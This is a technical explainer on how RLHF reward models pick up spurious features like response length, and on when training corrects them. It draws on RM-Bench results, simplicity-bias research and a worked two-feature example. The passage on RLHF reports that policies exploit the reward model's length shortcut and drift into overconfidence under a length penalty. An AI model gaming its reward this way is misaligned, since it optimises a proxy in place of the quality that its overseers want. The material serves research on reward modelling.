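# When reward models learn spurious features during training, and when they can be corrected

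## How a reward model is trained and what makes a feature spurious

A reward model is a neural network that gives a single score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it to rank responses as people would, so that it can stand in for human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and a language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. People tend to choose correct answers, but the answers they choose also tend to be longer, more neatly formatted or more agreeable to the person asking, and the reward model can lower its training loss by learning any of these patterns. A model that relies on a cue such as length instead of quality has learned a shortcut. How easily a developer can remove the shortcut may depend on when in training it formed.

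### Preference pairs, scores and the loss

The training data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels don't have to come from people. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early investigation of length in RLHF, used three datasets labelled in different ways. WebGPT contains 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open questions, labelled by human annotators. Stack pairs answers from the Stack Exchange technical forums and labels the one with more upvotes as chosen. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses but was instructed to make one of them worse, for example by being unhelpful, so the instructions determine the label and no annotation is needed.

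The network is usually a pretrained language model with a new last layer. It takes the prompt and response and produces a vector h that represents them together. The new layer, called the reward head, is linear and computes the score r = w·h + b from that vector. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), such reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

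Training depends on the scores only through the margin m, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts the margin into a probability that the chosen response wins, σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The loss for a pair is −log σ(m). At a margin of 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69; at a margin of 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the margin and the loss unchanged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference data therefore fix the scores only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 4.5 means little without another score for the same prompt to compare it with.

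The derivative of the loss with respect to m is −σ(−m), so each pair's gradient on the network's weights is scaled by σ(−m). This factor is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.018 at m = 4, about 28 times smaller than at m = 0. For a misranked pair the factor is larger, 0.88 at m = −2, but it never exceeds 1. Pairs that the model already ranks confidently therefore have little further effect on the weights, whatever the reason for the confidence. If length alone has produced a margin of 4 on a pair whose chosen response is also the correct one, that pair can do little more to train the model to recognize correctness.

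In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) derived the full gradient for reward models with a linear head and showed that a pair's update grows with the distance between the representations of its two responses, as well as with σ(−m). For the reward head itself, the size of the update is exactly σ(−m) times that distance. When they grouped pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, by margin, the gradients within each group still rose steadily with distance. Reasoning pairs, where a correct solution may differ from a wrong one by a single step, had the smallest distances and the weakest updates. Two responses that differ in obvious ways can thus change the network more than two that differ in one decisive error, even when the model is equally wrong about both pairs.

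### Core and spurious features

A core feature is a property that makes a response better, such as correctness. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not make the response better. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) states the distinction as an invariance, in which human preferences stay the same when the spurious features of a response change but the core ones do not. The paper adds that a spurious feature may well sway annotators. It still counts as spurious because nobody wants it to determine how the model behaves after training.

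Length is the best-documented example. In the three datasets Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer response is the chosen one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. These are aligned pairs, in which the spurious feature points to the chosen response. Nearly all the rest are conflict pairs, in which it points to the rejected one. The imbalance is mild, but the reward models trained on these data (built on Llama-7B, which is small by present standards) gave scores that correlated strongly with length. Across several answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT model ranked 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly, only about six points better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. The imbalance cannot be the whole cause of the correlation, because most of it remained on RLCD after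 the pairs were balanced by length.

Length is also a hard case, because a longer answer can be better if it explains more or covers an exception that a short answer leaves out. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers things like correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount the answer conveys. The judge was GPT-4, so the result concerns a prompted language model and not a trained reward model. This judge favored the information that usually comes with more words, rather than word count itself. It preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary answers to concise ones, but it preferred an original answer to a version padded by pasting that answer three times over.

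This makes it hard to sort features neatly. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if it carries no further information about the true reward once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. They concede that length may count as relevant under this definition, since it is a proxy for several things, some of them good. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical standard, which only requires that length not affect a reward model's score when correctness is held fixed.

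Their experiment applies this to school mathematics problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct one (171 words on average) and with a wordy version of the same correct answer (477 words). A reward model free of length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons, but none of the five models did. An older one, built on the DeBERTa network, was no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but often picked it when it was wordy. Several newer models instead scored correct answers lower when they were wordy, which Fein and colleagues connect to the curated data meant to correct the preference for long answers. A spurious feature can therefore either raise or lower the reward.

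### Three things "acquiring a feature" can mean

The claim that a reward model has learned length as a feature may mean that the network represents length, that the score depends on length, or that this dependence persists through further training. Experiments differ in which of these they detect, and the three may happen at different times.

A network represents a feature when the feature can be read from the network's internal vector h. Fein and colleagues found a direction for wordiness by averaging h over wordy correct answers and subtracting the average over concise ones. A pretrained language model may well have such a direction, along with some biases, before it is trained on any preference pairs.

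A reward model can represent length without using it to score responses. If p is a unit vector in the length direction, deleting that direction from h lowers the score by (w·p)(p·h), which is zero whenever the reward head's weights w are perpendicular to p, however clearly h encodes length. In the models Fein and colleagues examined, deleting the direction did reduce the length bias, which is evidence that the scores depended on it. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) measure dependence without needing such a direction. They compute the mean squared margin on ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features, so any nonzero margin reflects reliance on those features. They developed the measure for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the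 idea also applies to reward models.

Persistence is the hardest to establish, and the theory is more informative about it than the experiments. Moya and colleagues analysed DPO in a simplified setting where the features are fixed and the margin is a weighted sum of feature differences. The loss then has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. At the start, every pair has the same factor, 0.5, so the first step changes the weight on length in proportion to μ_s, the average amount by which chosen responses are longer than rejected ones. If μ_s is positive, length gets a positive weight immediately.

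To determine whether the model keeps that weight, Moya and colleagues set the gradient to zero and use an approximation valid for small margins. They find that the final weight on a spurious feature is "generically" nonzero if the feature differs on average between chosen and rejected responses, or if its differences correlate with those of a core feature. More data from the same source does not remove this weight, because it depends on the distribution, not the sample.

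The word "generically" hides an important exception. Take one core and one spurious feature, scaled so that the squared difference of each averages 1. Write μ_c for the average core difference and c for the average product of the two differences. Their equation then makes the final spurious weight proportional to

(μ_s − c·μ_c) / (1 − c²).

This is zero when μ_s = c·μ_c, meaning that chosen responses are longer by exactly as much as their higher quality predicts. Labels that follow the core feature alone, by the Bradley–Terry rule, satisfy this condition when margins are small. Length then still gains weight at the first step, but loses it if training runs long enough. The weight stays if annotators favour length for its own sake, or if the model's features only partly capture quality. Both seem likely in practice. A real reward model also learns its features during training, which may stop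 well short of any optimum. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), for example, trained its reward model in a single pass over the data. A model may therefore still rely on length when training ends, even if longer training would have removed that reliance.

### Measuring reliance with RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the most common test of whether a reward model's scores depend on style. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. In most domains GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a reward model cannot succeed by picking the answer from the stronger model. For chat prompts, the researchers planted factual errors in good answers and had annotators check the results. For code and mathematics, they sampled many answers and sorted them into right and wrong using unit tests and known solutions.

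Each answer has three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown, a way of formatting text with headings and bullet points. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a plain version, then summarised that version to make a concise one. Correct chat answers average 423 tokens (words or pieces of words) with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 in the concise style.

Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong answer, each written in three styles, which makes nine pairings. The Easy split contains the three pairings where the right answer has the richer style, Normal the three where the styles match, and Hard the three where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted. A model that scored answers on content alone would be about equally accurate on all three splits, while one that scored them on style alone would get 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. Accuracy on Normal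 therefore measures how well a model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones when their styles match, and the gap between Easy and Hard measures how much style affects its scores.

Among the models Liu and colleagues tested in 2024, the one with the best average scored 46.6% on Hard, worse than guessing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a series of reward models trained on tens of millions of curated preference pairs, nearly closed the gap.

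| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 | Liu and colleagues |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 | Liu and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
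| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |

The two V2 models without the "40M" label use the same training recipe but different base language models, and the gap for one is twice that for the other. How much a reward model relies on style therefore depends on more than its training data.

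A high Hard score alone does not show that a reward model is unbiased. As a crude baseline, Wang and colleagues reweighted the training pairs of their Gemma model by length alone. The model scored 72.0% on Hard but 46.3% on Easy, because it had gone from favoring longer responses to penalizing them. SOLAR shows a milder reversal. A small gap on RM-Bench does not rule out bias on other tests either, since Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was among the five models in which Fein and colleagues found a length bias. The benchmark also varies only length and formatting, so it does not measure whether a model rewards flattery or false confidence.

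Spurious features matter more in RLHF than they would if reward models only graded finished answers. RLHF trains a language model (the policy) to raise the reward model's score by any means that works, and exploiting a shortcut in the reward model is often the easiest. When Singhal and colleagues trained policies with RLHF in 2023, average answers in the WebGPT setting grew from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. The share was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack. Penalizing one shortcut can lead the policy to another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither problem occurred without the penalty.

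## The order in which neural networks learn simple and complex features

The condition derived above for a lasting spurious weight assumed that the model's features stay fixed. A real network forms its features during training, some long before others. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple features first and to rely on them most. If reward models have this bias, length should affect their scores before correctness does. The evidence for the bias comes from experiments on small image classifiers, artificial tasks and, more recently, language models, but no experiment in this section trained a reward model.

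Researchers have defined "simple" in at least five ways.

| Sense of "simple" | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong direction | One pattern is simpler than another if it has a larger singular value in the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. |
| Low frequency | When a sum of waves represents the target function, the components that oscillate more slowly are simpler. |
| Near-linear function | A feature is simpler if a decision boundary with fewer linear pieces reaches the best accuracy the feature allows. |
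| Low-order statistics | Averages of single inputs are simplest, then correlations between pairs of inputs, then relations among three or more. |
| Few computational steps | A feature is simpler if a shallower and narrower network can compute it. |

Length looks simple by several of these definitions. The number of tokens is a sum with one term per position, so it is linear, and adding a word barely changes it. By contrast, changing one digit can change whether a calculation is correct, and correctness depends on the relationships among many tokens.

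### Strong directions in a linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out why a network might learn patterns one after another. Their network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so it computes y = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same functions, but the second layer changes how the network learns them.

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which preprocessing can ensure. Training on squared error then depends on the data only through a matrix Σ, the sum of yxᵀ over the training examples. Its singular value decomposition splits the task into modes. Each mode pairs a direction in the input with a direction in the output, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two are associated. If the initial weights line up with the modes, each mode evolves independently, following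 its own equation.

For one mode, let a be the weight from its input direction to the hidden layer, and b the weight from the hidden layer to its output direction. The network's response along the mode is u = ab, and the error is smallest when u = s. Gradient descent with a small learning rate 1/τ gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

The growth of each weight is proportional to the other weight, so two small weights hold each other back. If they start out equal, the two equations combine into one:

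τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is small it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and it levels off as it approaches s. Starting from u₀, the solution is a sigmoid curve:

u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

Going from a small value ε to within ε of s takes about (τ/s)·ln(s/ε). Apart from the logarithm, learning time is inversely proportional to the strength s.

As an example, take two modes with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at u₀ = 0.001, and set τ = 1. These are the times at which they reach given shares of their final values:

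| Share of final value | Mode with s = 4 | Mode with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 2.35 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| 90% | 1.31 | 4.55 |

When the strong mode is 90% complete, the weak one has reached only 1.4% of its final value. Someone who stopped training then would conclude that the network had learned only the strong pattern. With a single layer, the equation would be τ dw/dt = s − w and both modes would be half complete at t = 0.69, so the delay between them comes from the product of two weights.

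Saxe and colleagues found that the curves also approximate learning in simulations that start from small random weights, and even in a network with tanh nonlinearities trained on 32 input patterns. They expected the accuracy of the approximation for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

The result does not carry over directly to a reward model, because a reward model has only one output, the score. Σ therefore has a single row and a single mode, so under the same assumptions the weights on length and correctness would grow together in fixed proportion. The model could learn one feature before the other only if the inputs were correlated or unequal in size, or if nonlinear layers had to construct one feature while the other was already available.

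### Low frequencies and near-linear functions

In nonlinear networks, the order depends on more than strength. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network with six layers of 256 units to fit a curve made of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when amplitude increased with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest.

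Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn low-frequency components of a function before high-frequency ones. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines it for any set of basis functions ordered by frequency. If we write the difference between the current network and its final fit as a sum of these functions, the low-frequency coefficients shrink faster during training. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this partly to high frequencies needing large weights, which gradient descent builds up gradually. High frequencies also need the weights to be finely tuned to one another. When the researchers randomly changed the weights of a trained network, the high frequencies deteriorated most.

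They also tested the effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by adding a wave to the labels of two digit classes. The network easily fitted a slow wave, which hurt its validation performance. With a fast wave, the validation loss fell while the network learned the real classes, then rose as it fitted the wave. Stopping training when the loss is lowest works here because the unwanted pattern is more complex than the real one. If the unwanted pattern is simple, as length seems to be, stopping early could leave the network relying on it rather than on the core feature.

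The third sense of "simple" concerns the whole function. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small batches of examples.) Write F for the network's predictions, L for those of the linear classifier and Y for the labels. I(F;Y) is the information that F gives about the labels, and I(F;Y|L) is the information that F still adds once L is known. The explained part is the difference,

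μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

In one task, a convolutional network had to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from the last five. By the time the network matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier explained 80% of the mutual information between the network's predictions and the labels. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have explained 31%. Three other tasks gave similar curves. In a further experiment, an 18-layer network was compared with shallower networks instead of a linear classifier. When the 18-layer network matched a 6-layer network's performance, the 6-layer network explained 72% of that performance, against 40% for a random classifier of equal accuracy, though the stages of learning were less distinct.

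The network also kept the linear part later in training, with μ staying near the linear classifier's own level even after the network fitted every training example. This does not establish that shortcuts last, because the linear classifiers in these tasks also worked on test data. Nakkiran and colleagues used no conflict examples, in which the simple function gives the wrong answer.

### From averages to correlations

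A perceptron is a single artificial neuron and, like a reward model, has one output. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, tracked a perceptron's weights as it learned to separate two classes. The weights first aligned with m, the difference between the class averages, then turned toward C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance within the classes. Later still, they reflected fourth-order statistics, which describe how sets of four inputs vary together.

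The previous section's formula for the final spurious weight has the same structure. The weight on length grows early in training because of the averages, and any later decrease comes from the correlation between length and quality.

To test the order of learning in larger networks, Refinetti and colleagues made three imitations of CIFAR-10 that preserved progressively more of its statistics. The simplest sampled each class from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real images, but no higher-order structure. The other two came from generative models of increasing quality. The team trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on each version and tested it on real images. For about the first 50 steps, training on the Gaussian images gave the same test accuracy as training on real ones. During those steps, the network trained on real images did no better than one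 that could learn only means and covariances. The better imitations matched the real images for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The order was similar in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing the checkpoints on altered ones. In one test, they edited images so that their mean and covariance matched those of another class. A network that uses only those statistics should assign the edited images to the new class. One family of networks did so for over 40% of images after about 1,000 steps, where chance is 10%. By the end of training, accuracy on such tests of low-order statistics had often fallen below chance, so the networks were no longer treating means and covariances as enough to identify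 a class.

That decline is compatible with the retention that Nakkiran and colleagues observed. They used real images, in which the early cue and the later ones usually agree, while Belrose and colleagues separated the cues. A network can stop relying on a simple cue alone and still give the right answers it first got from that cue. A reward model's accuracy on pairs where the longer response is also the better one therefore doesn't show whether the model still uses length.

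In text, the equivalents of these statistics are n-gram frequencies, meaning how often single tokens, pairs or longer runs occur. Belrose and colleagues proved the equivalence, then tested the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens or of pairs. The models' loss on this text reached a first low after 64 to 256 training steps, then rose until about step 1,000. It later fell below the first low, apparently because the models had learned to infer the pattern from the preceding text.

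### Complex features that a network never uses

A network that learns a simple feature first may later come to rely on other features too, or it may continue to rely on the simple one alone. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to test for the second outcome. Each example had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. On the simple coordinate, a single threshold separated the two classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed four linear pieces to separate them.

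The researchers then scrambled coordinates across test examples to find out which ones a trained network used. When they scrambled the simple coordinate, the network's score for separating the classes fell from 1.0 (perfect) to 0.5 (chance). Scrambling all the complex coordinates left the score at 1.0. In another experiment, the network still relied on one simple feature rather than 249 complex ones. Larger networks trained on images of a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph used only the digit, although one of the architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

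Networks could also rely on a simple feature when complex ones were more reliable. Shah and colleagues added noise so that the simple coordinate could predict only 95% of labels, while the complex ones, now with seven bands, still predicted all of them. Small fully connected networks got about 95% of test examples right and ignored the complex coordinates. Without the simple coordinate, the same networks reached 100%, so its presence had kept them from learning the better features. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

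In preference data, the simple feature predicts the label less completely than it does in these datasets. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network on pairs of digits and photographs in which the digit only narrowed down the label. For example, the digit 1 appeared with both automobiles and cats, so the network had to use the photograph to tell them apart. When Du later combined digits and photographs freely, the network labeled 99.7% of images with a 1 as "automobile" or "cat". It labeled 99% of the dogs shown with a 1 as cats. The network had learned a good deal about the photographs, but it used this almost only to choose among the labels that had appeared with the digit in training.

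In the preference datasets described earlier, length predicts the labels only weakly, so a reward model that relies on length alone still has much loss to reduce. It is therefore less likely to ignore correctness completely than the networks in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. It seems more likely to resemble Du's network, which learned the core feature even though the spurious one overrides it on some inputs.

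The amount of training data also affects which features a model learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, counting both the bits needed to state a rule and the bits needed to correct its errors. If a complex rule takes K more bits to state than a simple one but saves h bits per example, it gives the shorter description after K/h examples. For example, suppose a rule based on response length predicts 60% of preference labels and a rule based on correctness predicts 75%. The correctness rule saves about 0.16 bits per pair, so if it takes 1,000 more bits to state, it gives the shorter description after roughly 6,300 pairs. Marty and colleagues also predict that more data can lead a model to learn complex cues that are themselves unreliable.

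This theory describes an ideal compressor, not the individual steps of gradient descent, so training longer on the same data may have a different effect from adding data. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that simplicity bias in two-layer networks can become extreme as the loss approaches zero. The paper suggests that networks trained to a very small loss may be harder to adapt to new tasks.

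### Equal accuracy, unequal representation

In the experiments so far, the features competed to predict one label. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on 32 binary inputs to report two independent features through separate outputs, so the features did not compete. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard one was the parity of four other inputs, meaning whether their sum was odd. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one more slowly, but finished with perfect test accuracy on both.

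They then measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature. Let φ be the layer's activity with its average subtracted, f the value of the feature, and Wf the best linear prediction of φ from f. The share of variance that the feature explains is

R² = 1 − E‖Wf − φ‖² / E‖φ‖².

The easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one. Its share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature. In a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the examples formed two clusters, and the easy feature alone determined which cluster each example fell into.

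Learning order accounts for part of this gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Hard features can also be computed in more ways, and a network may represent intermediate steps in place of the final answer. The researchers therefore counted the variance from any combination of the inputs relevant to the hard feature. By this measure, the gap vanished and sometimes slightly reversed if the network had learned the hard feature first, but it remained large if the network had learned both features together. Explaining the bias thus required both learning order and the variety of ways to compute hard features.

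Features present in 10% of examples explained less variance than equally hard features present in 50%, although the network computed both perfectly. Deeper networks had a larger gap between easy and hard features, but width made little difference.

The bias also appeared in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to classify parts of letter sequences. Near the output, simpler features again explained more variance, as did features the model had to report earlier in its answer. In the encoder, the part that reads the input, features involving more letters were represented more strongly. Transformers trained on strings of nested brackets represented nesting depth most strongly in the encoder and the type of the first bracket most strongly near the output. On artificial English sentences, a feature with many possible answers,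 such as which noun was the subject, was represented more strongly than features with only two.

The order of learning does not always predict which feature dominates the representation. Plain convolutional networks and ResNets both learned an object's color before its shape, but only the plain networks represented color more strongly; ResNets represented shape more strongly. The ResNet result changed when the images contained several objects and each question had two possible answers. In the small networks, combining the Adam optimizer with moderate dropout (randomly switching off units) produced a slight bias toward the hard feature by the end of training.

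A feature with little variance can still control the output. By adding a suitable vector to the hidden layer, the researchers flipped the network's answers about one feature without changing those about the other. Flipping the answers about the hard feature took a smaller vector. When they kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still got the easy feature right, but its answers about the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. An analysis of only the highest-variance directions in a reward model could miss correctness even if the score depends on it.

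In another experiment, which resembles training a reward head, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the representations of networks that had learned both the easy and the hard feature. The new label depended equally on the two. The classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature when both features were highly predictive, but about equally on each when both were weakly predictive. A bias in a representation can therefore pass into a model built on it, though this effect may be weaker when the features predict the label as loosely as length does in preference data.

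### Language models

Recent work has found similar stages in language models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that predictions come to resemble those of longer n-grams as training goes on. Shorter n-grams still have some influence, and even late in training the models give too much probability to words that are common overall but unlikely in context.

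*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests competing strategies more directly. The researchers asked language models questions such as which of two countries is larger. A model can choose the country it has seen more often, always choose the one in a certain position, or compare the areas. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression that predicted the model's choices from all three factors. They measured each factor's importance by how much accuracy the regression lost without it.

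They first trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens, mostly ordinary text. When 0.1% of the data consisted of correct comparisons, the models relied most on frequency at around step 200 and had largely stopped by step 1,000. They then relied on position, and from about step 2,500 they increasingly gave the correct answer. With 0.01% or less, the models kept relying on position and never learned the comparison. With 1%, they went from frequency to the correct answer without a position phase. Whether the models learned the comparison thus depended on the share of correct comparisons in the data, but the frequency shortcut appeared on the same schedule in every case.

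In ordinary text, a few countries account for most mentions. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often each country appeared, in both the ordinary text and the added comparisons, the first phase, when the models relied on frequency, nearly disappeared, and the models learned the comparison sooner. With the natural distribution, the frequency shortcut lost most of its influence, but late in training the models were still more accurate when the right answer was also the more common country.

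The order was largely the same in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained without the added comparisons. For country area, the 32-billion-parameter model began to answer correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion model after about a trillion. The 1- and 7-billion models relied on position throughout. In the largest model, frequency dominated at the first checkpoint in 8 of 9 tasks that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong, so the early frequency phase was not partial knowledge of the answer. Chan and colleagues had causal evidence that the data produced the phases only for their small models, and only for this type of question.

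Two other papers cite earlier evidence of a bias in the transformer architecture itself. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes evidence that transformers struggle with functions whose output is sensitive to small changes in the input. Checking a long calculation is sensitive in this way, since one changed digit can make it wrong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on parity-like functions in which the bias was strong enough to make transformers fail on deliberately constructed noisy data.

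### Where the definitions disagree

These findings do not give a single rule for which feature a network learns first. The perceptron that Refinetti and colleagues studied used statistics of increasing order, but its decision boundary remained a straight line, so by the near-linear definition it never learned anything more complex. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that low frequency does not always translate into low-order statistics, because frequency describes the function a network learns, while the statistics describe the data. The paper also raises the possibility that networks favor patterns because they occur often, not because they are simple, and that frequent patterns tend to be simple.

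The effects of evening out country names and of making features rarer give some support to the idea that frequency influences which features networks learn first. Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, since Lampinen and colleagues found a bias between easy and hard features that occurred equally often. This matters for correction because rebalancing the data can change how often a cue predicts the label, but it does not make correctness easier to compute.

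Most of the controlled tests depend on features that researchers designed. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the lack of a general definition of a feature. In a real preference pair, no one can randomize the correctness of the responses without changing anything else.

Most of these networks started from random weights, whereas a reward model usually starts from a trained language model. Refinetti and colleagues repeated their experiment with a ResNet18 that had already learned from ImageNet, a much larger image collection. It learned faster but used the statistics in the same order. That network still had to adapt to new images, but a language model may already represent much of what a reward model needs. A feature that took billions of tokens to learn may then have high extractability, meaning that it is easy to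 read from the representation, and could affect the score as early as length does.

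## Why a shortcut learned first can slow or block the intended feature

Even when a pretrained model already represents both length and correctness, a new reward head starts without useful weights on either. The two weights then grow at different speeds. They also affect each other, because a pair's gradient shrinks as its margin grows, whichever feature produced the margin. This happens in a linear reward model with two features, which is simple enough to solve.

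### A reward model with two features

Suppose the score depends only on correctness and length. For each preference pair, let c be 1 if the chosen response is the better one and −1 if it is the worse one. Let s be 1 if the chosen response is longer and −1 if it is shorter. To make length the more conspicuous feature, let it enter the model as 3s. The margin is

m = w_c·c + w_s·3s.

The chosen response is better in 90% of pairs and longer in 80%, and the two are independent given the label. It is therefore both better and longer in 72% of pairs, better but shorter in 18%, worse but longer in 8%, and worse and shorter in 2%.

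Both weights start at zero, so every margin is 0 and every pair has the factor σ(−m) = 0.5. Gradient descent raises w_c at a rate of 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 and w_s at a rate of 0.5 × 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9. The model then multiplies w_s by the length difference to compute a margin, which applies the factor of 3 a second time. After one small step, length therefore contributes 2.7 to the margin for every 0.4 from correctness, 6.75 times as much. If length differences had size 1, the ratio would be 0.75, and correctness would contribute more from the start.

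*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for very wide classifiers in the neural tangent kernel regime, an approximation in which the output is linear in the weights. If a spurious feature matches the label with probability p, the network learns it faster than the core feature when the spurious feature's strength times (2p − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength. In the example, that product is 1.8 and the core feature's strength is 1.

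The table shows gradient descent with very small steps. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so time 4 means 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Time | Contribution of correctness | Contribution of length | Margin when the chosen response is better but shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.51 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.06 | −0.77 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.19 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 1.16 | −0.34 |
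| 6.6 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.81 |

Until about time 6.6, length outweighs correctness and decides how the model ranks every pair, giving it an accuracy of 80%. After that, correctness decides the ranking, and accuracy rises to 90%. The model now correctly ranks the 18% of pairs in which annotators chose a better but shorter response, but incorrectly ranks the 8% in which they chose a longer but worse one.

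The limits follow from the loss, which is lowest when each margin equals the log-odds that the label is right given both cues. The log-odds of independent cues add, so correctness contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20 and length contributes ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39. The size of the length differences affects only the speed of learning. Training never removes the reliance on length, so given two equally good responses, the finished model still assigns the longer one an 80% chance of winning.

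If the chosen response were better in only 75% of pairs, correctness would end up contributing ln 3 = 1.10, less than the 1.39 from length. In pairs where the two cues conflict and correctness favors the chosen response, the margin would stay negative however long training ran, ending at −0.29. Correctness would change the model's confidence but not which response it ranks higher, so accuracy would stay at 80%, the same as always picking the longer response.

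The problem is milder in the real preference datasets described earlier, where length matches the label in at most 63% of pairs. By this analysis, a reward model that could detect correctness well enough to predict 70% of labels would eventually favor the correct response when length and correctness conflict. Heavy reliance on length in such data suggests that the model detects correctness poorly or that training stopped too soon.

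### Reliance that fades and reliance that the data reward

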